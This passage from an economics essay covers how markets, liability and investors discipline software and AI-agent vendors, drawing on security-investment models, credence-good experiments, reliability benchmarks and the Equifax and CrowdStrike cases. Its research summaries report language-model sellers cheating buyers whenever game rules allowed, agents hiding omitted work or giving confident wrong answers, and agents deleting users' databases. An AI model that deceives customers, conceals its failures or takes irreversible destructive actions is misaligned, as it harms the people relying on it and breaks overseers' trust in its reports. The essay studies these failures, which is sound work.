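Competition among AI companies could produce the same delay. A late correction is good enough if the early failures are small, but not if customers give agents access to critical systems while the companies are still competing for market share. The strength of the comparison depends on switching costs. A company that can replace its agent in an afternoon can leave a vendor whose agent performs badly, but one that has rebuilt its accounts department around a vendor's agent is about as locked in as Anderson's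 firm with its 100 copies of Office.

### How much insecurity is rational

Even without lemons, externalities or a race, a sensible company would leave some vulnerabilities unfixed. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their model uses four quantities:

- v is the probability that an attack will succeed if the firm spends nothing extra.
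- L is the probability that an attack will occur, multiplied by the loss from a successful one.
- z is the amount the firm spends on extra security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack will succeed after the firm has spent z.

Without extra security, the expected loss is vL. Spending z reduces it to S(z, v)L, so the firm's expected net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

As in Tsoy's model, each additional dollar buys less safety than the one before, and no finite sum removes the risk entirely. The firm should stop at the amount z\* where the next dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss:

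−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1

For example, suppose a firm faces a 20% chance of an attack, which would succeed half the time and cost the firm $10 million if it did. L is then $2 million, and the expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that spending z dollars on security cuts an attack's chance of success from v to S = v / (1 + z/250,000), so that $250,000 halves it and $750,000 cuts it to a quarter. The firm does best by spending $250,000, which lowers the expected loss to $500,000 and the total cost, including security, from $1 million to $750,000. A 5% chance of a breach remains. Spending $750,000 would reduce that chance further but bring the total cost back up to $1 million.

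Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and it is usually well below that. For one family, they also found that firms should spend little or nothing on protecting extremely vulnerable information, because the protection costs too much for the benefit it brings.

The well-known 37% limit depends on the choice of function. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but under which a firm should spend almost 50% of the expected loss. When he slightly relaxed one technical condition, the figure could approach 100%. He also saw no reason to think that the original functions describe any real system. His criticism does not affect the more general result that a firm should stop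 spending before it is perfectly safe.

This result helps the optimists in one respect, because continuing breaches don't prove that companies are neglecting security. It also fits Odlyzko's suspicion that thorough security was never worth its price. But L includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose a breach in the example would also cost outsiders an expected $3 million. When everyone's losses are counted, the same calculation gives a best amount of $750,000. The firm would still choose $250,000, leaving society $500,000 worse off in expectation.

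Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses from their model, because it assumes a firm that cares only about its average loss, and firms don't treat a small chance of ruin that way. A vendor could follow their advice on small failures and still have no guide to the risk of a disaster.

### Agents whose work nobody checks

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies some of these ideas to AI agents. Its central assumption is that the cost of having an agent do a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the work falls much more slowly. This is because verification takes human time and expertise, and the results of some decisions take years to appear. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

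The model also assumes that agents have broad freedom to act, and that their work can meet every measurable target while missing what people wanted. Suppose an agent reconciles 10,000 invoices overnight for a few dollars, while an accountant would need months to check them. A firm that pays the accountant has higher costs than a competitor that trusts the agent. If the errors eventually hurt lenders and suppliers more than the firm, skipping the check is profitable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the flawed work enters the economy looking like useful output.

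This is the same kind of externality as in Varian's example, with unverified work in place of an unprotected computer. The pressure to deploy before anyone can check the work resembles Anderson's race to ship early. However, Anderson thought network effects rewarded haste, whereas *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that they will favour firms whose results people can trust.

The information problem is closer to Grigg's version than to Akerlof's, since the vendor, like the buyer, may not know whether the work is sound. Using a second AI system to check the first may not solve this, because the two are likely to miss the same flaws. The result could resemble vendor-paid certification, with many approvals that are weak evidence of sound work, although the cause would be the similarity between the systems rather than the examiner's fee.

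The assumption about verification is the most doubtful part of the argument, because much of what agents do is far easier to check than to do. Tests can check a program, and software can confirm in seconds that a backup still exists. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* acknowledges that better monitoring tools would make verification cheaper, and recommends investing in them. Dourado's objection applies here too, because unverified work is a market failure only if the harm exceeds the cost of preventing it. When an agent deletes its own user's files, most of the harm falls on that user and so isn't external.

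For a reckless agent, the timing of the check matters as much as its cost. An accountant can still correct a wrong invoice a month later, but nobody can undo the deletion of the only copy of a database. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests building systems that fall back on safe, conservative behaviour when human oversight fails. Such an agent would stop and ask before deleting anything it couldn't restore, even if nobody was watching. The vendor would have to pay to develop this caution, and would recover the money only if customers could recognise the caution and would tolerate the interruptions.

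## Experiments on goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

Customers can reward a cautious agent only if they can recognise one. People learn the quality of many products by using them, and economists have studied when such learning works and tested it in laboratory markets.

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before buying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only after buying. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers cannot judge even then. For example, a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city knows that she has arrived, but not whether the driver took a needlessly long route.

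Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists use "credence good" for two kinds of purchase. In the first, such as a taxi ride, the buyer sees the result but doesn't know what she needed. In the second, such as organic vegetables, she knows what she wants but can't tell whether she got it. Software security is closer to the second kind. Even a breach doesn't prove that the software was bad, because the company may have bought good software and been unlucky.

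### A laboratory market for repairs

Dulleck and colleagues created a laboratory market for a credence good, with 936 students as buyers and sellers. The market works like one for car repairs. Groups of four buyers and four sellers play for 16 rounds. In each round, every buyer's car has a fault that is equally likely to be minor or major, and the buyer doesn't know which. Sellers post one price for a minor repair and another for a major one. If a buyer decides to trade, the seller learns what is wrong, does one of the two repairs and charges one of the two prices.

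A minor repair costs the seller 2 points and fixes only a minor fault. A major repair costs 6 points and fixes either fault. A working car is worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who doesn't trade in a round receives 1.6 points. Participants could exchange four points for one euro, and earned 14 euros on average.

Suppose a seller posts prices of 6 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one, the most common pair in the basic version of the market, and a buyer arrives with a major fault. An honest seller does the major repair and charges 8, so both sides earn 2 points. A dishonest seller does the minor repair, which leaves the car broken, and still charges 8. The seller then earns 6 points and the buyer loses 8.

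Doing too small a repair is undertreatment, and doing a larger one than the car needs is overtreatment. Overcharging means doing a minor repair and billing for a major one. Dulleck and colleagues tested four possible remedies, in all 16 combinations:

- Liability: the seller has to fix the fault, but can charge either price.
- Verifiability: the buyer can see which repair the seller did, so the seller has to charge the matching price.
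- Reputation: buyers can recognise sellers they have dealt with before, but don't learn how other buyers fared.
- Competition: buyers can choose among all four sellers, where otherwise the computer pairs each buyer with one.

With none of these in place, a purely selfish seller always does the minor repair and charges the major price. The buyer gets a working car half the time, so a visit is worth 5 points minus the price. Since staying at home is worth 1.6 points, the buyer will accept a price of 3 at most. The seller would earn only 1 point at that price and would also rather stay at home, so standard theory predicts no trade.

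Theory also predicts that either liability or verifiability alone would make the market work perfectly. Under verifiability, a seller could post prices of 6 and 10 and earn a profit of 4 on either repair. Buyers would see that this seller could gain nothing by cheating.

In the experiment, sellers cheated often, though less often than theory predicts. Even with no remedy in place, 27% of them did the right repair in every round. The table shows undertreatment as a share of buyers with a major fault and overcharging as a share of buyers with a minor fault.

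| | Undertreatment, no rule | Overcharging, no rule | Undertreatment under verifiability | Overcharging under liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reputation nor competition | 53% | 88% | 60% | 75% |
| Reputation | 56% | 62% | 38% | 70% |
| Competition | 73% | 79% | 53% | 70% |
| Both | 64% | 62% | 36% | 66% |

Liability was the remedy that worked. It raised the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved from 18% in the basic market to 84%, while verifiability left it at 16%. Undertreatment disappeared under liability only because the rule made it impossible. It is more informative that buyers traded 82% of the time instead of 45%, and that the overcharging that continued did little damage. Verifiability failed partly because sellers hardly ever posted the prices that would have removed their reason to cheat.

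Competition lowered prices by about two points and attracted more buyers, but it didn't make sellers more honest overall. When there were no rules, reputation reduced overcharging but not undertreatment, which hurts buyers most. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may even have made buyers too trusting.

Buyers tried to punish bad sellers. In the markets without liability, competition or reputation, they traded 57% of the time after a successful repair but only 32% after undertreatment. This did not stop the cheating, partly because a seller who always did the minor repair still fixed the car of every customer with a minor fault, and those customers had no reason to complain.

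The vendor of an AI agent faces a similar choice. It can spend money to make the agent confirm that a backup exists before deleting anything, or it can skip the check. Most deletions are harmless, so most customers of a vendor that skips the check would still get what they asked for.

In an earlier experiment by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, the game was equivalent to one in which every car has a major fault, which turns the repair into an experience good. Reputation and competition both made that market much more efficient. Dulleck and colleagues think this may be partly because buyers in that simpler game always discovered cheating, whereas in their own game it could go unnoticed. If so, optimists are right about failures that customers always notice but wrong about carelessness that only sometimes causes trouble.

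Results were better when buyers could see which repair they had received, choose among sellers and remember them. Undertreatment fell to 36%, and the market achieved 46% of the possible gains. A log of an agent's actions gives buyers similar information, since it records what the agent did but not whether that was enough. Buyers of agents can also read reviews, which the students couldn't.

The success of liability is less encouraging for self-correction, which has to work without legal compulsion. Liability was also easier to enforce in the laboratory, where the computer did so perfectly and at no cost. A real customer has to prove in court that the work was inadequate.

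### Language models as sellers

Two recent studies replaced the students with language models. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran single-round markets in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all four buyers and all four sellers. Every buyer approached a seller when there was liability, and none did without it. Sellers with no stated objective, or with instructions to maximise their own earnings, cheated whenever the rules let them. Human sellers in a matching online experiment were much more honest, and only 15% to 20% overcharged.

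Human buyers were right to be suspicious of AI sellers. With no rules in place, 44% to 50% of them approached a seller they knew was an AI system, while 66% approached a human seller. Markets with AI sellers achieved about 38% of the possible income, compared with 61% for all-human markets. Liability removed the difference, and about 78% of buyers then traded whether the seller was human or AI.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play the game for 16 rounds, which gave buyers time to learn. Sellers soon cut their prices and nearly all buyers started trading, but the cheating continued. In markets with competition and no rules, sellers with no stated objective undertreated 87% to nearly 100% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for the students in the same conditions.

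The AI buyers paid attention to prices and largely ignored the sellers' incentives. When they faced self-interested sellers whom they could recognise from round to round, the four buyers in a group together earned an average of $55 over the whole game, less than the $102 they would have earned by never trading. But they earned $160 when they couldn't recognise the sellers. When the sellers had no stated objective, recognition instead raised the buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. Companies that let agents choose suppliers can't assume the agents will punish bad ones.

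The sellers' instructions mattered far more than the market did. When Erlei and Meub told the sellers to care only about fairness, or only about the total earnings of buyer and seller, undertreatment fell to between 2% and 6% in the same markets. Customers can't normally see such instructions. In another of Erlei's experiments, human sellers could delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. When buyers could see the objective, sellers who chose considerate objectives won most of the business and the market outperformed an all-human one, but this improvement disappeared when the objective was hidden.

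These experiments are weak evidence about how agents treat real customers. The researchers told the models to play a role in a game and stay in character, and newer models may behave differently. A reckless agent also isn't trying to cheat anyone. But the experiments suggest that competition between sellers won't reliably produce careful AI systems when buyers cannot see how careful those systems are.

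### Which agent failures customers notice

Agent reliability is an experience good for some failures and a credence good for others. When an agent deletes a shop's order database, the staff notice at once and can usually tell which agent did it, so they can complain, demand compensation or switch agents. The main drawback is that they learn that the agent is unreliable from the damage itself, which is ruinous unless they have a backup.

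A buyer may never discover that an analysis is subtly wrong. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, calls such failures "confident-wrong" and contrasts them with crashes and delays, which are obvious. For example, an agent might summarise a contract in fluent legal prose but mix up which party has to compensate the other. The client could sign the contract and never have a dispute that exposed the mistake.

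Omissions are similar. An agent preparing a sales report might fail to open one region's file, leave the region out and not mention it. The report looks complete, so the manager gives the agent more work. An agent that admitted the failure would look worse, so customers who judge by appearances could reward the vendor whose agent hid it.

A rare catastrophic tendency is hard to detect for a different reason. Everyone would notice a catastrophe, but hardly any customer would see one before choosing a vendor. Suppose a careful vendor's agent causes a disaster once in a million tasks, and a reckless vendor's agent once in 100,000. A customer who gives an agent 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of a clean record with the careful vendor and a 90% chance with the reckless one, so she can infer almost nothing from a clean record about which vendor she chose. A thousand such customers could see the difference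 by pooling their records, but only after, on average, about 10 disasters with the careful vendor and 100 with the reckless one.

Customers' experience with an agent also goes out of date. Mittal notes that a provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing its advertised skills. A customer who has used an agent for a year may therefore know little about its current version.

### Has reliability improved with capability?

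If customers reward reliability, agents should become more reliable as vendors compete. The best test of this so far is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan, two leading defenders of the optimistic view, helped design it. The team evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling problems, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service.

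Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures between them:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task. They ran each task five times.
- Robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20% of the time, then compared the agent's accuracy with its normal accuracy.
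- Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results. They asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation, and how much harm results. Another language model judged this from the record of the agent's actions.

They averaged the first three into an overall score and kept safety separate. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would have an excellent average, even though the catastrophes matter most.

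Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models' confidence estimates matched their overall success rates more closely, and these models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks. But they remained inconsistent, and on GAIA their confidence estimates were no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

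The flat score doesn't mean that agents fail as often as they used to. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes as the average, over all tasks, of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Imagine an agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. It gets a perfect score of 1. A better agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task gets only about 0.81, if measured over many attempts. Most customers would prefer the second agent. The measure is useful because it separates reliability from ability, but for the same reason it can miss an improvement that customers care about.

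The results give optimists some support, because rule-breaking fell without any law setting a standard for it. The study can't show whether customers, researchers or the vendors' own safety teams caused the drop. Inconsistency hardly improved, even though customers can easily notice it by repeating a task, so visibility alone doesn't ensure a fix. The study also can't measure rare disasters. Its five normal attempts at each of 26 customer-service tasks would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, and that their AI judge could be unreliable.

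### When agents advertise to other agents

Customers have less and less contact with the agent that does the work, because agents can delegate tasks to one another. Mittal models an open network in which anyone can publish an agent and list its skills. An agent looking for help can see the listed skills but not how often the other agent succeeds. A provider that spends money on reliability therefore has the same listing as one that exaggerates, which makes the network a market for lemons.

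Delegation also hides errors. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, and any mistake spoils the final answer, the chain is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), assuming they fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same tasks, as Mittal expects of agents with similar training, the chain would be right more often.

Mittal proposes to add what the listings lack. Providers would publish test results that others can reproduce, buyers would set tasks to which they already know the answer, and the network would keep a record of each agent's results and discount the record when the underlying model changed. Honest advertising pays when

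c > g

where g is what a provider gains by exaggerating once, and c is the total cost of keeping up the exaggeration, including the cost of passing tests and of losing future business when caught. The model assumes that agents keep the same identity long enough to build up a record. If a provider can discard a bad name and register a new one, c falls.

The argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of a real network. It is plausible for frequent mistakes, which a few dozen test tasks would reveal. The same tests would probably miss a rare catastrophic tendency, so c would be low for the failures that matter most.

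### Promising to pay for failures

A vendor could also show confidence in its product by promising to compensate customers when the product fails. A careful vendor would expect to pay less often than a careless one, so the promise would cost it less. In principle, customers could then identify good vendors without understanding the product, much as a long warranty suggests that a washing machine is well made.

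Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, models when such promises can work for expert services that rely on AI, such as legal advice or audits. The client cannot judge the work, so the promise has to be large enough to cover the expected loss even though some failures can't be proved. It also has to be small enough for the provider to pay and for a court to enforce. These conditions give

v / θ ≤ the smaller of K and m × v

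where v is the value of the job, θ is the chance of proving a failure when one happens, K is the most the provider can pay, and m is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce. Courts in many countries reduce or refuse payments that look like a penalty rather than compensation.

For example, suppose a job is worth $100,000 and the client could prove 80% of failures. The provider has to promise $125,000 for a proven failure, so that the expected payment after a failure is $100,000. If courts enforce at most 1.2 times the loss, the limit is $120,000, which is too low. If they enforce up to three times the loss, the promise works as long as the provider has the money.

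Bauer argues that better AI could make failures harder to prove. Bauer assumes that as AI improves, different models will have more of their remaining errors in common, so a client's AI checker is more likely to miss them. In the example, if 60% of errors are shared and the checker has a 50% chance of having the same blind spot, the chance of proving a failure drops from 80% to 56%. The provider would then have to promise about $179,000.

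Insurance could raise the amount a provider can pay, but in January 2026 US insurers gained standard clauses for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Bauer applied the model to 24 combinations of service and country, assuming moderate overlap between the AI systems that do the work and those that check it. Promises remained workable in 12 combinations if insurance paid out and in 4 if it didn't. These counts depend on parameters that Bauer chose rather than estimated. For instance, the count without insurance rises from 4 to 10 if providers' own capital equals 25% of the insured amount instead of 15%.

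*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) finds that an insurer's financial backing helps clients distinguish good providers from bad ones only if the insurer inspects the providers it covers. If it charges every provider the same premium without inspecting them, careless providers can make the same promise to clients as careful ones.

Both models concern professional firms whose staff are supposed to catch the AI system's mistakes, so they apply only loosely to companies that sell agents directly. The difficulty of proving a failure also disappears when a mechanical check can confirm it. Anyone can check that a database is gone, though the parties may still argue about whose instructions caused the loss. The limit on what a vendor can pay matters more in catastrophes. A vendor could credibly promise to cover a shop's lost orders, but not the collapse of a national payment system, because the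 damage would exceed the vendor's assets.

Customers are therefore most likely to get vendors to reduce agents' frequent and obvious mistakes, such as crashes, wrong bookings and deleted files, provided they can switch vendors. Large customers may also be able to do this for hidden errors if they pay for tests and audits. No single customer can do much about a disaster that happens once in a million tasks. The vendor sees far more tasks than any customer, and an insurer or regulator could combine records from several vendors, but each would need a reason to look. Customers' complaints about everyday mistakes could still prevent such a disaster if they led the vendor to remove a cause common to both.

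## Share prices and customers after breaches and outages

If investors sell a company's shares after a failure, its managers have a reason to prevent failures even when no customer can judge its work. Researchers measure investors' reactions with event studies, which compare the change in a share price after a piece of news with the change expected from the wider market's movement.

### How an event study works

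Researchers first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, usually from several months of prices before the news:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how strongly the shares respond to the market, and α is their average daily return when the market stands still. The abnormal return is the part of the day's movement that this line doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

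Suppose a retailer's shares have an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day it announces a breach, the market falls 0.5% and its shares fall 2.6%. The expected return is −0.6%, so the abnormal return is −2.0%. The next day the market rises 1% and the shares rise 0.7%. The expected return is 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −0.5%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −2.5%. If the retailer was worth $10 billion, its shareholders lost about $250 million because of the news.

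A company's share price also moves for reasons unrelated to the breach, so researchers average the price changes across many breaches. If these other movements typically amount to 3.5% over three days, the average for 43 breaches has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and researchers would probably miss a true fall of 0.3%. With 800 breaches, they would probably detect it.

The method misses some losses however large the sample is. It captures slow losses, such as customers who leave when their contracts expire, only if investors foresee them within the window. It also misses any fall in the share price before the announcement caused by people who already know about the breach. Jun Ying, an executive at the credit bureau Equifax, sold almost $1 million of shares ten days before the company disclosed its 2017 breach, and went to prison for insider trading. His sale was too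 small to move the price, but widespread selling of that kind would have hidden part of the reaction. Researchers also can't use the method to study breaches that were never disclosed.

### Investors' reactions to breaches

The early studies found the largest falls. In 2003, Campbell, Gordon and colleagues published a study of 43 breaches that newspapers had reported between 1995 and 2000. The companies' shares fell by about 2% on average over three days, a result of borderline statistical significance. The fall was about 5.5% for the 11 breaches in which intruders reached confidential data, though that is too few breaches for a precise estimate. Share prices did not change significantly after the other breaches.

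Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan (2004) studied 66 breaches from 1996 to 2001. The breached companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value, or $1.65 billion, within two days, while companies that sold security products gained about 1.4%. Many of the breached companies were internet companies at the height of the dotcom boom, when investors could quickly change their minds about a share.

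Later studies mostly found smaller falls in share prices. Alessandro Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Rahul Telang (2006) looked at 79 breaches of personal data and found that share prices fell by about 0.6% over the day of the announcement and the next, but that the effect then faded. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) compared breaches before and after the attacks of September 2001 and found that investors reacted much less in the later period, perhaps because they had learned that breaches rarely did lasting damage to a business.

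Vernon Richardson, Rodney Smith and Marcia Watson (2019) studied the largest of these samples in *Much Ado about Nothing*, with more than 800 breaches at some 400 companies. Shares fell by less than 0.3% in the days around the announcement. Apart from a few catastrophic cases, the difference between these companies and similar ones without a breach disappeared within days. The researchers also found no difference in later profitability or audit fees.

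Research by Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues (2021) offers more support for the optimistic view. They studied about 200 attacks between 2005 and 2017 and found that when intruders took personal financial information, the company's shares fell by about 1% over three days. Shareholders lost much more than the attacks cost in direct expenses, which suggests that investors also expected damage to the company's reputation. Sales growth then slowed at large companies and retailers, and boards cut chief executives' bonuses and paid more attention to risk. This is a kind of self-correction, though it happened at companies that had just suffered a serious breach.

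Tanimura and Wehrly, by contrast, found in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information* that companies losing customers' data suffered no reputational penalty on average, though companies that lost their own employees' data did. They concluded that direct costs were the main deterrent. If so, the size of the deterrent depends heavily on the law, which decides who pays for what.

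There is less evidence from Europe, but it is similar. Ford (2023) found only weak signs that share prices fell after 45 breaches at British and other European companies. However, shares fell after 25 fines under the EU's data protection law, by 1% on average over three days.

Share price reactions can look more alarming in dollars than in percentages. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) reports an average loss of $309 million on the day the news appears, with larger losses for companies attacked for the first time. For a company worth $100 billion, a $309 million loss is about 0.3% of its value.

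The results conflict so often that a meta-analysis has pooled 63 studies, covering 20,936 breach announcements, to try to explain the differences. Pooling reduces noise, but it can't correct for journals' preference for significant results or add breaches that companies didn't disclose.

Those missing breaches may be the worst ones. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and 3.6% for the withheld ones. Some of the larger fall may have been a reaction to the concealment, but Amir, Levi and Livne infer that managers withhold the more serious attacks. They estimate that managers disclose an attack only once investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

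Since December 2023, US rules have required listed companies to report any cyber incident they judge to be material. By November 2025, only 36 companies had filed a report under the heading created for these incidents.

### Investors' reactions to flawed products

A breached company usually runs software that someone else wrote, so a fall in its share price puts no direct pressure on the vendor that could fix the flaw. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, studied the vendors instead, using reports of new vulnerabilities from newspapers and industry sources. The 2007 published version covers 147 announcements.

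Telang and Wattal found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when someone reported a vulnerability in its product. The average loss was roughly $860 million, though Microsoft's size raised that figure. Losses were greater when the flaw was severe, when no patch was ready, or when the vendor was small or had strong competitors. Investors thus seem to have rewarded some of the right things, including quick repairs.

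The 0.6% can't apply to every flaw, though. A vendor with 50 published vulnerabilities a year would lose about a quarter of its value annually if each one permanently cut its share price by that much. Journalists presumably chose flaws that looked serious, and some of the losses may have reversed after the window closed. A new vulnerability was also more newsworthy in the early 2000s than it is today, when the National Vulnerability Database adds about 130 a day. The study is therefore good evidence that flaws once lowered vendors' share prices, but a poor guide to the size of the effect now.

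### Whether customers leave

Surveys suggest that fewer customers leave a company after a breach than say they would. In 2017, the security company Gemalto surveyed 10,000 consumers worldwide, and 70% said they would stop doing business with a company that suffered a breach. In a 2016 RAND Corporation survey by Lillian Ablon and colleagues, only 11% of Americans who had received a breach notice said they had stopped dealing with the company. This figure depends on people's memories, so purchase and usage records are better evidence.

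Ramkumar Janakiraman, Joon Ho Lim and Rishika Rishika (2018) obtained such records from a retailer with several sales channels, such as shops and a website. They compared customers whose data was stolen with customers whose data was not, before and after the breach was announced. Affected customers cut their spending by about a third relative to the others. But many also moved their purchases to one of the retailer's unbreached channels, and the most loyal customers reacted least. The comparison may understate the total effect, because unaffected customers also heard the news and could have bought less.

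Dana Turjeman and Fred Feinberg studied a breach with more embarrassing consequences, at a matchmaking website for people seeking extramarital affairs. All the users learned of the breach at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so Turjeman and Feinberg predicted what each user would otherwise have done from how earlier members had behaved at the same stage of membership. In the three weeks after the announcement, paying male users in the United States became less likely to search or send messages and more likely to delete their photos. Three weeks is too short to tell whether these changes lasted.

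In a student thesis, *Valuing Companies' Data Safety*, Ferrari compared sales with share prices and found that customers reacted less strongly than investors. That fits the rest of the evidence, although company-wide sales figures can easily hide a reaction among the customers a breach affected.

Customers therefore react to breaches, but often by changing how they use the company rather than leaving it. The buyers of an AI agent could do the same after an accident, for example by letting it book hotels but removing its access to the payment system. This would protect them from the worst mistakes, and the vendor would keep the subscription. The vendor would learn something was wrong only if it noticed which tasks customers had stopped letting the agent do.

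### Equifax, whose data subjects were not its customers

Equifax collects information about people's debts and sells it to lenders, employers and others. In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, released a fix for a serious vulnerability. Equifax failed to install it on one of its systems, and intruders got in through the flaw in May. They went unnoticed until the end of July, partly because an expired security certificate had disabled the equipment that inspected network traffic. They took records on about 147 million Americans, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers.

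Equifax announced the breach on 7 September. Its shares fell from about $143 to about $93 in six trading days, cutting its market value by roughly $6 billion, apparently because investors expected a heavy penalty. The chief executive left before the end of the month.

The 147 million people whose data was exposed could not punish Equifax by taking their business elsewhere, because most had never chosen it. Its customers were the lenders who had sent it the data, and most of them stayed. Revenue grew by 7% in 2017 and by another 1% in 2018, and the share price returned to its earlier level about two years after the breach was announced. Annual revenue rose from $3.4 billion in the year of the breach to $5.7 billion in 2024.

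The more lasting penalty was legal. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with US federal and state authorities and affected consumers. By the end of that year, its total costs from the breach, including new security technology, had reached about $1.7 billion. Insurance covered $125 million of this. The total was around a tenth of the company's value before the breach, but less than $12 for each person whose records the intruders took.

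The penalty did change Equifax's behaviour. It replaced its senior technology and security managers and committed $1.25 billion to rebuilding its systems over three years. But in spring 2022, a coding error on an older system that had not yet been rebuilt led Equifax to send lenders wrong credit scores. For nearly 300,000 people, the score was off by at least 25 points. Many of them would have had no way of knowing why a lender had turned them down or charged them more.

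### CrowdStrike's accident

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is the closest case in this literature to an accident that a reckless AI agent might cause. CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July the company sent new detection settings that used 21 inputs, but the code that read the settings received only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing input from beyond the end of the list. Because Falcon runs inside the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

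The mismatch had been in the product for months without causing any small crashes that people could have learned from. Earlier settings had accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so Falcon never needed to read it. The new settings required Falcon to read it, and a bug in CrowdStrike's checking program let them through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, and that their insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss.

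CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11% on the day of its July 2024 outage, when the market as a whole fell by less than 1%. Two weeks later they were down 36%, a loss of about $30 billion, but they had fully recovered by late November. A three-day event study would have covered much of the fall and none of the recovery.

Few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. In the autumn of 2024, it was still keeping 97% of its recurring revenue from existing customers, less than a percentage point below the level before the outage, after offering them free products and more flexible terms. CrowdStrike reported "continued strong retention" in its results for the three months to April 2026. Its annual recurring revenue had reached $6.26 billion by the end of October, up 27% in a year, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.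 put the company's value at about $235 billion in November 2026, compared with about $83 billion on the day before the outage.

Switching costs probably explain part of this loyalty, since replacing a security product on thousands of computers is slow and risky. But customers may also have decided that years of good protection outweighed one terrible morning, particularly if CrowdStrike had fixed the fault. Retention figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

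### Who paid for the outage

The *Commitments and Contingencies* note in CrowdStrike's annual accounts lists outage costs, after insurance, of $60.1 million and $117.7 million for the two financial years to January 2026. CrowdStrike recorded another $18.1 million in the three months to April 2026. The total of $196 million, which excludes revenue given up in discounts, is under 4% of Parametrix's estimate of the damage and about 11 days of CrowdStrike's current revenue. CrowdStrike described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expected its insurers to cover all of them.

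Delta Air Lines has tried hardest to make CrowdStrike pay more. It cancelled about 7,000 flights and lost around $500 million, according to Aviation News Online's *Delta can pursue lawsuit against CrowdStrike over IT outage*. Delta's contract with CrowdStrike limited the vendor's liability and excluded indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyers told Delta in August 2024 that the limit was in the single-digit millions, which is less than 2% of the loss.

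Delta sued that October, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge partly granted CrowdStrike's request to dismiss the case. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasises the claims she threw out because two sophisticated companies could have written a different contract. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) focuses on her decision that Delta may still try to prove gross negligence, which could let it recover more than the contract's limit.

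The judge cited Delta's claim that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer, as Stempel reported for Reuters. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. According to CrowdStrike's accounts to April 2026, the case was still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence.

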